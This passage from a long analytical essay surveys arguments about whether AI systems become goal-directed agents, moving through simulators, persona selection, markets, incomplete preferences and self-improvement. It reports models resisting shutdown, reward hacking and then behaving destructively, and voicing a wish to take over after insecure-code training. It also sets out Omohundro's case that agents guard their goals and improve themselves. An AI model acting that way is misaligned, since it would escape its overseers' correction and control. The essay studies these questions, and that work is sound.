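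Selecting AI systems for usefulness can also go wrong. Drexler's main fear is that AI will become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgement and their ability to act for themselves, as social media feeds have done by maximising engagement. This is close to Christiano's worry about measurable goals, which Drexler cites. Drexler denies that the AI system has aims of its own, but he still describes an optimisation process, one that developers and customers carry out together.

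The essay is weakest on the burden of proof. Drexler says that people who fear autonomous AI must show that every sufficiently capable system would become dangerous, while he needs to show only that one kind of design stays under control. In his proposed arrangement, some models draft plans, people choose between them, other models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and a safe design at one company doesn't protect anyone from an unsafe one elsewhere. If Gwern is right that requiring human approval becomes a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster, companies will also be tempted to remove the people who choose between plans.

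A single AI system resisting shutdown would not refute Drexler, because he allows that imitation or a particular training method could produce such behaviour. A better test would be to remove stories and discussions about self-preservation from a model's training data, then train it on ordinary long tasks. If models trained this way still protected themselves in many unrelated situations, and further training merely taught them to hide this behaviour, then selection for doing tasks would be producing drives.

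### Language models as simulators

Imitation, a side issue for Drexler, is central to the simulator account. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) discusses models such as GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. It distinguishes the *simulator*, the trained model, from the *simulacra*, the characters and other things that appear in the text the model generates. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a person walking to a shop and a rock rolling downhill without having either destination as a goal. Similarly, a language model can write both sides of a quarrel, and it will have an ambitious villain fail through overconfidence if such stories usually end that way.

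janus calls the general claim the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. The model also has no direct incentive to control its prompts, because during training it never generates text or influences what it will see next. This argument is weaker for current models. In reinforcement learning a model does generate text, and what it writes at one step affects what it sees at the next.

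A simulator with no goals can still produce a dangerous character. Scott Alexander, in *Janus simulators*, considers the possibility that a pure text predictor is harmless but becomes dangerous when developers train it to simulate one particular agent, which may have bad goals. WillPetillo (2025), in *Simulators vs Agents*, writes that a model may behave well only because it is imitating someone who does. WillPetillo thinks real systems combine features of tools, agents and simulators in proportions that depend on how developers train them.

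The most developed recent version of this view is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It proposes that a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters in the first stage of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, the researchers ask what sort of character would give the answer it contains, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

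This explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Insecure code has no direct connection to these desires, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model still learned to write it, but the wider change didn't occur because writing it no longer suggested a malicious character. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

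In another test, researchers began a Claude model's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips". It's very unlikely that Anthropic's training had rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard example of an AI's goal in stories about AI takeover.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. In an intermediate case they describe, developers train a model to keep users talking, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. The switching mechanism would then be directed at longer conversations even if none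 of the characters wanted them.

An experiment with coin flips gives some evidence against the simplest version. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would work out a probability with dice, and if tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The researchers then had the model continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred, whereas the same model before its later training gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. This is far from a hidden plan, but it shows that later training did more than shape the Assistant's own replies, since the Assistant's preferences also affected what the model wrote as the user.

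Reinforcement learning could weaken the account further. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so their skill at pursuing a win can't come from imitating a character. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their model predicted behaviour just as well during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but they give no measurement. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, acknowledges that longer training might make AI less like a character. A commenter on its LessWrong version predicted instead that much more reinforcement learning would distort the existing character without replacing it.

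A model that pursued the same aim whichever character it was playing would be evidence against the simulator account, especially if the aim made no sense for any human, fictional character or earlier AI in its training data. So far, models mostly show no consistent goals outside the conversations that developers train them on. For example, when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

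### Amodei's doubts about power-seeking

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this research to criticise the standard argument that AI will seek power. According to that argument, a model trained on a wide variety of tasks learns a general habit of gaining power, because doing so helps with many of them, and carries the habit over to the real world at people's expense.

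Amodei says people who reason this way mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. They assume that a model has a single narrow goal and works out everything else from it. He replies that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from their training text. Later training also teaches them *how* to do a task, so they needn't derive their methods from the goal alone.

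He doesn't think this makes AI safe. Models develop many strange behaviours, and he expects some to be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game and must eliminate the other players to win. It could also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without having calculated that power would be useful.

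Amodei illustrates how odd this psychology can be with an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments. The company told Claude not to cheat, but the environments made cheating possible. After cheating, Claude behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and that doing so would help the company understand the environments.

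One critic replied that Amodei was generalising from systems too weak to show the effect. Power-seeking already helps to explain behaviour in economics, games and computer security, where competition is fierce and the stakes are high. The critic argued that an AI that never sought power in any form would not be strong enough for the most ambitious tasks. Even if it were, someone else could build a stronger AI that did seek power.

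Another commenter defended Amodei by imagining a programming agent that understands why taking over the world might help it finish its code. If training has shaped the agent to write code, and not to maximise the probability that the code gets written, it may not act on that argument. People often ignore valid arguments of this kind. But they also carry out plans that require extensive reasoning from goals to means, such as putting astronauts on the Moon.

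Yudkowsky has rejected the idea that having many goals makes a system safer. Suppose an AI values paperclips and staples, and each costs one unit of resources. It scores *p* paperclips as ln *p* and *s* staples as 2√*s*, so extra paperclips lose their value faster than extra staples do. The total is highest when one more of either adds the same amount:

1 ÷ *p* = 1 ÷ √*s*, so *p* = √*s*

With 110 units of resources, the AI makes 10 paperclips and 100 staples. With 1,001,000 units, it makes 1,000 paperclips and a million staples, so about 99.9% of its resources go to staples. Adding more goals wouldn't prevent this, and the AI would always want more resources.

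The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the AI maximises the sum of its goals, an assumption Amodei disputes. Variety alone does not make a system safe, so his better argument is that training can shape how a model works as well as its goals. The critic's point about competition doesn't contradict this, because it concerns what people will build later.

Amodei's doubts would look mistaken if power-seeking increased steadily with ability and was about as strong in models that developers had given very different characters. The critic's position would be harder to defend if AI could run large, competitive projects for years and take only the resources and authority those projects required. Amodei's own, more moderate warning is harder to test because he deliberately avoids saying how the disaster would happen.

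### Large models as social technologies

In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that the debate about intelligent agents is misconceived. People have always used invented characters to pass on what they know, and the article describes chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. The model behind the character is a statistical summary of an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes language models more as a new form of information retrieval than as minds.

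Markets and bureaucracies also summarise what large numbers of people know. A price compresses the details of production into one number, and a census reduces millions of lives to a few categories. These summaries make it possible to coordinate a whole society, but they leave things out. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let people buy wheat without inspecting it, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix just enough good wheat into a poor batch to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar conflicts, in which the people harmed may find it even harder to explain what happened to them.

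Proponents of this view deny that language models are optimisers, even though optimisation produces them, and cite research in which models' errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer. They also doubt that optimisation can do the work of government. The Work Projects Administration, which created public jobs in the United States during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. An expected utility maximiser could make that choice only if someone had already made the political decision of how much each goal was worth relative to the other.

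Critch also compares AI with markets, but for almost the opposite purpose. He uses the market as an example of a process that could destroy humanity without anyone intending it, whereas Farrell and colleagues use it to make AI seem more familiar and to turn attention away from superintelligent agents. Markets and printing changed the world, often painfully, and people responded with deposit insurance, financial regulators and libel laws. Farrell and colleagues don't suggest that such remedies appear automatically, and they warn that the owners of large models may take most of the gains.

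The two uses differ mainly over whether people remain involved. Farrell and colleagues describe technologies that depend on people to supply the beliefs, values and new ideas. Critch's production web begins as a market of this kind and then replaces the people. The history of printing and banking is a good guide to the first situation but of little use for the second. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, similarly object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual system, which suggests considering the people and systems around a model before calling it autonomous.

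Developments since 2025 have made this account less convincing. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or missing in their training data. By January 2026, according to Amodei, models were already making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, which had no existing solutions to retrieve. AI agents also now complete long software tasks in which they have to notice their mistakes and change course. Farrell and colleagues claim only that *scaling up* existing designs won't turn them into agents, and developers have also added tools and a lot of reinforcement learning. The claim may therefore still be true, but it is no longer very informative about the systems in use.

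The article concedes that future AI could be more like an agent. The clearest evidence of such AI would be systems that formed new goals and revised their beliefs from experience with little human direction, or organisations that ran well for years without people. Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to test their view against predictions about superhuman AI, so it is more useful as a guide to what researchers should study than as a forecast.

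### Beard on agency as a description

Beard's doubts are broader, because they apply to humans as well as machines. Beard thinks agency is not a *natural kind*, by which Beard means a category that reflects how the world is and not just what is useful to us, with a clear boundary or a clear property that its members share. Beard compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. For Parfit, once you know how someone's memories and character connect over time, there is no further fact about whether they are the same person. Likewise, once you know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be no further fact about whether it is *really* an agent.

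Beard worries that people who treat agency as a natural kind also assume that it has a natural end point, the expected utility maximiser. The usual argument for this is that an agent with circular preferences loses money. Beard replies that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. Suppose you would rather be a good writer than a mediocre one, but have no preference between either of those and being a lawyer. You might swap good writing for law, then law for mediocre writing, and end up worse off. You can avoid this, without ranking law against writing, by only accepting a swap if you strictly prefer the new career to the one you have. You could describe this policy as maximising *something*, but you could describe almost any behaviour that way.

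Commenters raised several objections:

- On one well-known view, a natural kind is any concept that earns its place in a science. Agency would then qualify as easily as many concepts in biology.
- Utility maximisation isn't central to agency. Showing that it is unrealistic leaves the broader idea of a goal-driven system untouched.
- Evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce goal-directed behaviour, so the concept may be natural for anything that senses the world and moves around in it.
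- People want AI to achieve goals for them, and Beard offers no alternative way to build it.

Beard conceded in reply that the focus on utility maximisation might be misplaced, that "natural kind" is probably not itself a natural kind, and that the lack of an alternative is a clear weakness. After these concessions, the claim about categories matters less than Beard's argument about what happens when people describe AI as an agent.

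Beard illustrates this with a story about the Manhattan Project. When workers became careless with enriched uranium, the physicist Leo Szilard told them to treat it like a mule that was trying to kick them. Uranium doesn't try to do anything, but imagining that it did made people safer and didn't change how the uranium behaved. AI may be different, because describing it as a ruthless pursuer of goals could help to make it one. Such descriptions can end up in its training data, and developers who expect goal-directed systems may choose training methods that produce them.

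Flint had earlier made a version of this argument about design, warning that engineers who assume a powerful AI must contain a fixed decision procedure will build one that does, and overlook designs that people could keep correcting. janus quoted the warning in 2022 and offered GPT as an example of a different design.

Some evidence suggests that descriptions of AI in training data affect how models behave. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which increasing the share of text about badly behaved AI in a model's early training made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Anthropic has accordingly trained models on stories about admirable AI. The experiment supports Beard's concern about data but doesn't show whether such descriptions matter more than rewards for completing tasks. If heavy reinforcement learning produced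 the same goals in models trained on very different accounts of AI, the self-fulfilling prophecy would be a minor influence. Beard's broader claim would be in doubt if researchers found one measurable property, shared by people, animals and AI systems, that reliably predicted which of them would keep pursuing a goal in new circumstances.

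## Whether a market differs in kind from an agent

Beard doubts that agency has a clear boundary, and markets are a good test case. A market allocates goods about as reliably as many agents pursue their goals, but nobody in it needs to intend the overall result. If markets lack something that every agent has, the difference between optimisation and agency is more than a choice of words.

### What a market optimises

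Suppose a harvest fails. At the old price, people want to buy more grain than farmers have, so sellers can charge more. As the price rises, some buyers switch to other food and merchants bring in grain from elsewhere, until the amount people want to buy matches the amount for sale. If the price rises too far, sellers are left with unsold grain and lower the price again.

These changes also pass back through the chain of production. *A market is a neural network* compares this to backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each part of a neural network contributed to an error. Suppose a baker makes 50 loaves from a sack of flour and sells them for $2 each. Ignoring other costs, the sack is worth $100 to the baker. If a miller gets ten sacks from a tonne of wheat, the wheat is worth $1,000 to the miller. When the price of a loaf rises to $2.20, the wheat becomes worth $1,100, even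 if the farmer knows nothing about bread. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) derives a general version of this calculation for firms with many inputs and outputs, provided prices are fairly stable.

Prices settle if all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of one never reduces demand for another. Otherwise they may not. Left and right shoes fail this condition, because people buy fewer right shoes when left ones become more expensive. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf described an economy with three goods in which prices cycle forever.

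When prices do settle, the *first welfare theorem* describes the result. It has these conditions:

- Every buyer and seller is too small to influence prices.
- People can trade everything they care about, so no factory can pour smoke over its neighbours without paying them.
- Everyone knows what they are buying.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

The outcome is then *Pareto efficient*, which means that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

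Real markets break all of these conditions to some extent. But even a perfect market wouldn't optimise for a single best outcome. Two hungry people can divide ten loaves in eleven ways without cutting any, and all eleven are Pareto efficient, including the two in which one person gets everything. The efficient outcome a market reaches depends on what people owned at the start. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power needs a ranking of outcomes, and Pareto efficiency gives only a partial ranking because it can't compare an equal split with a very unequal one.

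### Why total demand may not look like one buyer's

A market might still behave as if it were a single buyer whose tastes blended everyone's. Economists call this imaginary buyer a *representative agent*. An invented village shows how the idea can fail. Clara owns 18 apples and always eats two apples with each banana. Dev owns 18 bananas and always eats two bananas with each apple. Both can trade with other villages at the going prices.

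| Prices | Clara eats | Dev eats | Village total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple $1, banana $1 | 12 apples, 6 bananas | 6 apples, 12 bananas | 18 apples, 18 bananas |
| Apple $4, banana $1 | 16 apples, 8 bananas | 3 apples, 6 bananas | 19 apples, 14 bananas |

When apples become four times as expensive, the village eats more of them, because the higher price makes Clara richer and she likes apples. Although Clara and Dev each choose consistently, their combined purchases are inconsistent. At the first prices, the village had $36 to spend and bought 18 apples and 18 bananas, when it could have bought 19 apples and 14 bananas for $33. A single buyer who did this would have to prefer 18 of each. At the second prices, both baskets cost $90, and the village bought the one with 19 apples and 14 bananas.

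In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that an economy of perfectly rational buyers can produce almost any pattern of total demand, with no more buyers than there are goods. The pattern must vary continuously with prices and depend only on relative prices, and total spending must equal the available income. The result holds as long as no price is close to zero. So the rationality of individual buyers puts almost no limit on how their total demand responds to prices.

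The theorem shows what can happen without showing that it usually does. If everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, it wouldn't matter who had the money, and a representative agent would exist. The theorem also concerns total quantities. Two researchers searched the economics literature for a proof that a market can't have a coherent ranking of any kind, and found nothing general enough.

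### Peppers and mushrooms

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought that the distribution of wealth made markets a better model of intelligent systems than a single utility function. Nate Soares disagreed, and later wrote up their argument as a dialogue with an example. Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. With *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms, their utilities are:

Alice: log *p* + ½ log *m*

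Bob: ½ log *p* + log *m*

Alice therefore cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Once they have traded until neither wants to trade any more at three peppers per mushroom, Alice has six times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob has one and a half times as many. The dialogue swaps these ratios. With the ratios corrected, Alice and Bob would both refuse the dialogue's trade of 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. But its point still holds if an outsider offers 60,000 peppers instead.

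| Who owns nearly everything | Before the trade | After the trade | Change in the owner's utility | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 180,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | +0.03 | Accept |
| Bob | 30,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 90,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | −0.06 | Refuse |

The price is the same in both cases, so an outsider who knows only the price can't predict the answer. The answer also depends on who is rich.

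In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth concluded that such a system can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. He suggested describing it as a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member insists on pepperoni pizza and another on mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle, if the number of options is finite. Competition eliminates systems that lose money by trading in circles, but there is no similar reason for it to eliminate systems whose choices depend on their history. He therefore expected committees to describe people and other real systems better than single utility functions do.

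Soares replied that Wentworth was describing the outcomes too crudely. If a market treats "Alice gains 60,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 60,000 peppers" as different outcomes, its answers are consistent. Wentworth answered that such a market would still turn down free money. Suppose someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 richer.

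Soares thought sensible people wouldn't let that happen. They would accept both deals, compensate each other, or agree beforehand to take whatever came. On this view, a group of sufficiently capable agents that want resources will find a way to act as one agent.

### Contracts that turn a committee into an agent

Wentworth came round to this position, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and a co-author, David, explained how such an agreement could work. In their example, John (Wentworth) prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would accept a swap from mushroom to pepperoni.

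Before John and David know what swaps they will be offered, they sign a contract. Each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. For example, the contract might lower their chance of getting mushroom from 30% to 20% and raise their chance of getting pepperoni from 40% to 50%, while anchovy stays at 30%. Both expect to do better, and they have an incentive to sign further contracts until the pair has a single ranking.

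The argument holds only if John and David have similar beliefs about future offers and agree on how to share the gains. One commenter imagined two people dying on a desert island, where a boat might arrive with room for only one of them. Neither would sign a contract that saved only the other.

*Why Not Subagents?* asks why economists who think a market has no representative agent haven't become rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. The answer may be that contracts among millions of strangers are expensive to design, explain and enforce. Wentworth similarly said in the dialogue that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start arranging side deals. Soares accepted that many existing systems are better at avoiding exploitation than at taking free gains.

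An ordinary market isn't a single agent in the sense that Soares and Wentworth were discussing, partly for practical reasons. If the traders were AI systems that could easily make binding agreements, the market might become much more like a single agent.

Engineers have also built agents out of markets. In an early design called the Hayek machine, small programs bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the program that acted before it, takes one action, collects any reward, then sells control to the next bidder. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for pouring a cup of tea. The program that pours will pay up to 10 for a kettle of boiling water, so the program that boils the water will pay nearly as much for a full kettle. No program needs a model of the whole task. According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, later researchers proved that with a different kind of auction, an equilibrium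 of the market produces the best possible policy for the whole system.

From the outside, such a robot is an agent. Unlike an ordinary market, it has a single source of reward, which makes it easy to retarget, because changing that reward redirects every program in it. Redirecting an economy usually requires taxes, laws or a large shift in who has money.

### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

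Soares and Wentworth asked whether a market has one complete ranking of outcomes. Lacking one would distinguish markets from agents only if every agent had such a ranking. The usual argument that every agent does is the money pump, which holds that someone with circular preferences will lose money by trading. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson considers the reply that such a person could refuse to pay. He answers that anyone who really prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to pay at least a tiny amount to get it.

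That argument works against circular preferences, but a person can also have *incomplete* preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. According to *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022), someone who is indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever one offers a small pay rise, while someone whose preferences are incomplete may still be unable to choose. The essay suggests that many serious medical decisions involve incomplete preferences, such as whether to continue a harsh treatment that probably won't work or to die comfortably in a hospice.

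Beard's writer, who doesn't rank writing against law, avoids the money pump by accepting only a career that is strictly better than her current one. But if she starts as a mediocre writer and could become a good one by first spending a year as a lawyer, this rule makes her refuse the year in law and miss the opportunity.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a better rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who follows it never chooses anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. A good writer may become a lawyer, but she won't then become a mediocre writer, because she has already turned down being a good one. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can plan backwards from the last one. A mediocre writer who plans this way can also accept the year in law because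 she knows what it leads to.

Thornley argues more broadly that AI safety researchers had often cited nonexistent theorems to claim that a system must either maximise expected utility or waste resources. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention waste or exploitation, and it assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson offers a money-pump argument for completeness, but it works only if the agent doesn't follow a rule like Thornley's.

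One objection is that Thornley's rule in effect completes the writer's preferences, because after she gives up good writing, she always chooses law over mediocre writing. But she does so only because she gave up good writing. If she had never had the chance to be a good writer, she might choose either. Her choices are path-dependent, like those of Alice and Bob's market.

*Why Not Subagents?* offers a more serious reply, about agents that can't predict what offers are coming. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B and picks one at random. Either choosing B will lead to an improved version of A (a 60% chance), or choosing A will lead to an improved version of B (a 40% chance). The agent misses the improvement half the time. If its designer makes it always choose B, it misses the improvement only 40% of the time. Training might fill in an AI system's missing preferences in the same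 way, without the system detecting any loss.

Thornley accepts that this could happen, but says it depends on the offers. If the two chances were equal, always choosing B would make no difference. He also points out that an agent that could foresee the offers could avoid all these losses and keep its preferences incomplete. His argument about what logic requires is the stronger one. Whether training tends to produce complete preferences is an empirical question, and the reply gives some reason to think it might.

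Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI safer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind his 2024 result about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the switch, not about the tampering itself. Under these conditions, many agents would try to prevent shutdown because they could achieve more if they kept running. Thornley proposes training AI systems to have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later. Because this lack of preference is not indifference, a small benefit from running longer wouldn't be enough to make the system prefer it.

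If Thornley's design works, it would produce an agent that plans and pursues goals without a complete ranking of outcomes. Many people already seem to be agents of this kind. So lacking such a ranking can't be what makes a market different in kind from an agent.

### Selection among firms

A market also selects among the firms in it, because badly run ones go bankrupt. This sounds like natural selection, and some people expect it to produce firms as well adapted to making money as animals are to surviving. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that firms don't copy themselves accurately enough. He relied on an equation by George Price:

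change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Suppose half of all firms keep careful accounts. Those firms start 1.1 new firms each on average, and the others start 0.9. If fitness is the number of new firms a firm starts, and the trait is 1 for careful firms and 0 for the others, the average of fitness times trait is 0.55. The product of the two averages is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.05. If new firms copy their parents exactly, the share of careful firms rises from 50% to 55% in one generation. If new firms' habits are unrelated to their parents', the share doesn't change.

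DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene that gives a 3% advantage can therefore last the 768 generations it needs to spread through a population, and other genes can then build on it. Firms are copied less accurately, because a firm's character depends heavily on its senior staff, who can't be duplicated when it creates a subsidiary. Yudkowsky added that even if firms did copy themselves perfectly, there have been at most about ten generations of them. Bankruptcy supplies only a few bits of selection. The hundreds or thousands of bits needed to specify a complex feature of a firm come mainly from the people who designed it.

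Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that if firms could clone themselves, the descendants of one extremely efficient firm would by now have taken over every industry. Instead, large firms tend to become sluggish and struggle to preserve the culture that made them successful. Gwern describes a market as a machine for weighing offers, not for thinking. People mostly come up with the offers inside firms, which run on plans and orders. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars who saw firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would report large green areas joined by red lines, and might be surprised to hear anyone call this a market economy.

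Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that firms copy one another's successful ideas without reproducing, and that franchises copy a whole business model. Selection can also matter even when it produces nothing complex. For example, if a few self-copying machines lose the part that makes them stop copying themselves, their descendants may very quickly outnumber the rest.

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for firms made of people, but it doesn't apply to the automated firms in Critch's production web, whose managers are software and could be copied exactly. Selection among such firms might work much more like evolution, with generations that last days instead of decades.

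### Firms as group agents

Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations already are intelligent agents, and that people share the planet with them without recognising them as such. Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more careful account in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They say an agent has states that represent how things are, other states that represent how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. It must also keep these states reasonably consistent. A group can meet these conditions, but adding up its members' opinions may not be enough.

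Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory. They agree that they should build it only if demand is high and costs are low.

| | Is demand high? | Are costs low? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building the factory and a majority votes against building it. To act as an agent, the board needs a way to notice and resolve the conflict. It might vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows from them, but then it would build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. That decision would belong to the board, since a count of the directors' opinions on the factory could not explain it.

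A firm can have such procedures, along with budgets and strategies that outlast the people who wrote them. *A market is a neural network* similarly says that markets aren't agents but contain agent-like firms, whose aims may conflict with consumers' welfare. Its example is Volkswagen, which wrote software to cheat emissions tests.

Markets only partly meet List and Pettit's conditions. A wheat price arguably represents something about the next harvest, and traders keep prices fairly consistent between cities by buying wheat where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. But a market has no state that represents how it wants the world to be. When a famine raises the price of grain, merchants bring in more if hungry people can pay for it. If they can't pay, nothing in the market registers the famine as a failure. A firm whose plan had gone equally wrong would normally notice and revise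 it.

This seems a better place to draw the line than the lack of a single ranking. But it depends on how a system is organised, which can change. A group of firms that adopted shared targets and a procedure for enforcing them would move some way towards being a group agent.

### Measuring agency

List and Pettit's test requires knowing how a group works inside. Other researchers have tried to detect agency from behaviour, and many of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. *Decomposing agency* summarises this as the idea that people think of something as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. Its examples include cats and countries.

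Traders often take half of this stance, attributing beliefs to the market, when they say that it expects a cut in interest rates. Attributing desires to it is less helpful, since supply, demand and the distribution of wealth usually predict more. Under Dennett's approach, someone could therefore treat a market as an agent for some purposes, but would seldom have good reason to.

*Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, turns the idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. Suppose both explanations seem equally likely beforehand. If the observed behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000 under the device explanation and one in 100 under the agent explanation, the system is ten times as likely to be an agent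 as a device, so the probability that it is an agent is about 91%.

This method would probably favour describing the grain market as a device, because a simple rule about shortages and prices already predicts most of what happens. It would also count against treating Clara and Dev's village as an agent, since no consistent preference for fruit explains its purchases. But the result depends on which rules and goals the researcher considers, and on how likely each one seemed at the start.

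*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a numerical measure of goal-directedness instead of a choice between two labels. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal, more or less reliably, than by guessing at random. A system that repeatedly chooses between two options scores 1 bit per choice if it always takes the one that serves the goal better, about 0.53 bits if it does so 90% of the time, and zero if it does so half the time.

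The pepper market shows how much this score depends on what the observer can see. If many such markets, half dominated by Alice and half by Bob, are each offered 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, half accept and half refuse. For an observer who sees only the price and the offer, no goal predicts the answers better than chance, so the score is zero. If the observer also knows who is rich and allows the goal to depend on it, they can predict every answer, and the score is the full 1 bit.

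Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. It is unclear whether to apply this test to a market as a whole or to the merchants in it. Suppose a government announces that it will seize all stored grain next month, and merchants start selling their stocks before any is seized. The market has responded to a change in what storing grain would lead to, so it seems to pass the test. But it passes because each merchant does, and a researcher who modelled the merchants separately would not need to treat the market as another agent.

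*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that this problem is unavoidable because whether something counts as an agent depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary, which variables they track, and what they accept as a goal or an adaptation. For example, an economist may see an ant colony as a market in which strong scent trails work like high prices, while a biologist sees a single organism looking for food. Both descriptions can predict where the ants will go.

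Which frame is better depends on the purpose, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. Someone predicting how a grain market will respond to a drought can ignore agency and look at grain stocks and incomes. But a cartel of grain merchants can read a new law and plan its response, so anyone predicting whether it will try to get around the law should treat it as an agent.

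## Self-improvement: what each view predicts and what has happened

When an AI company uses its models to build better ones, observers can describe this as an agent improving itself, an economy whose firms improve one another's tools, or a research process in which AI does a growing share of the work. These descriptions lead to different forecasts about who will hold the gains and what could stop the process, whereas either description of the ant colony could predict where the ants would go.

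*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the argument that started the debate, made by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument includes no reason why the machine would take on the work, and it depends on the assumption that each improvement isn't much harder to find than the last.

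### An agent that rewrites itself

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any agent would improve itself to serve its goals better. Suppose an agent's only goal is to prove theorems, and it proves one a day and expects to run for 1,000 days. If it spends the first 50 days rewriting its code and becomes 10% faster, it will prove 1,045 theorems instead of 1,000. The same reasoning applies to most other goals if the agent expects to run for long enough.

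Omohundro also expected such an agent to protect its goals while it changed everything else, because a successor with different goals would not pursue the original ones. An agent that can't be sure the next version will share its goals therefore has a reason not to build it.

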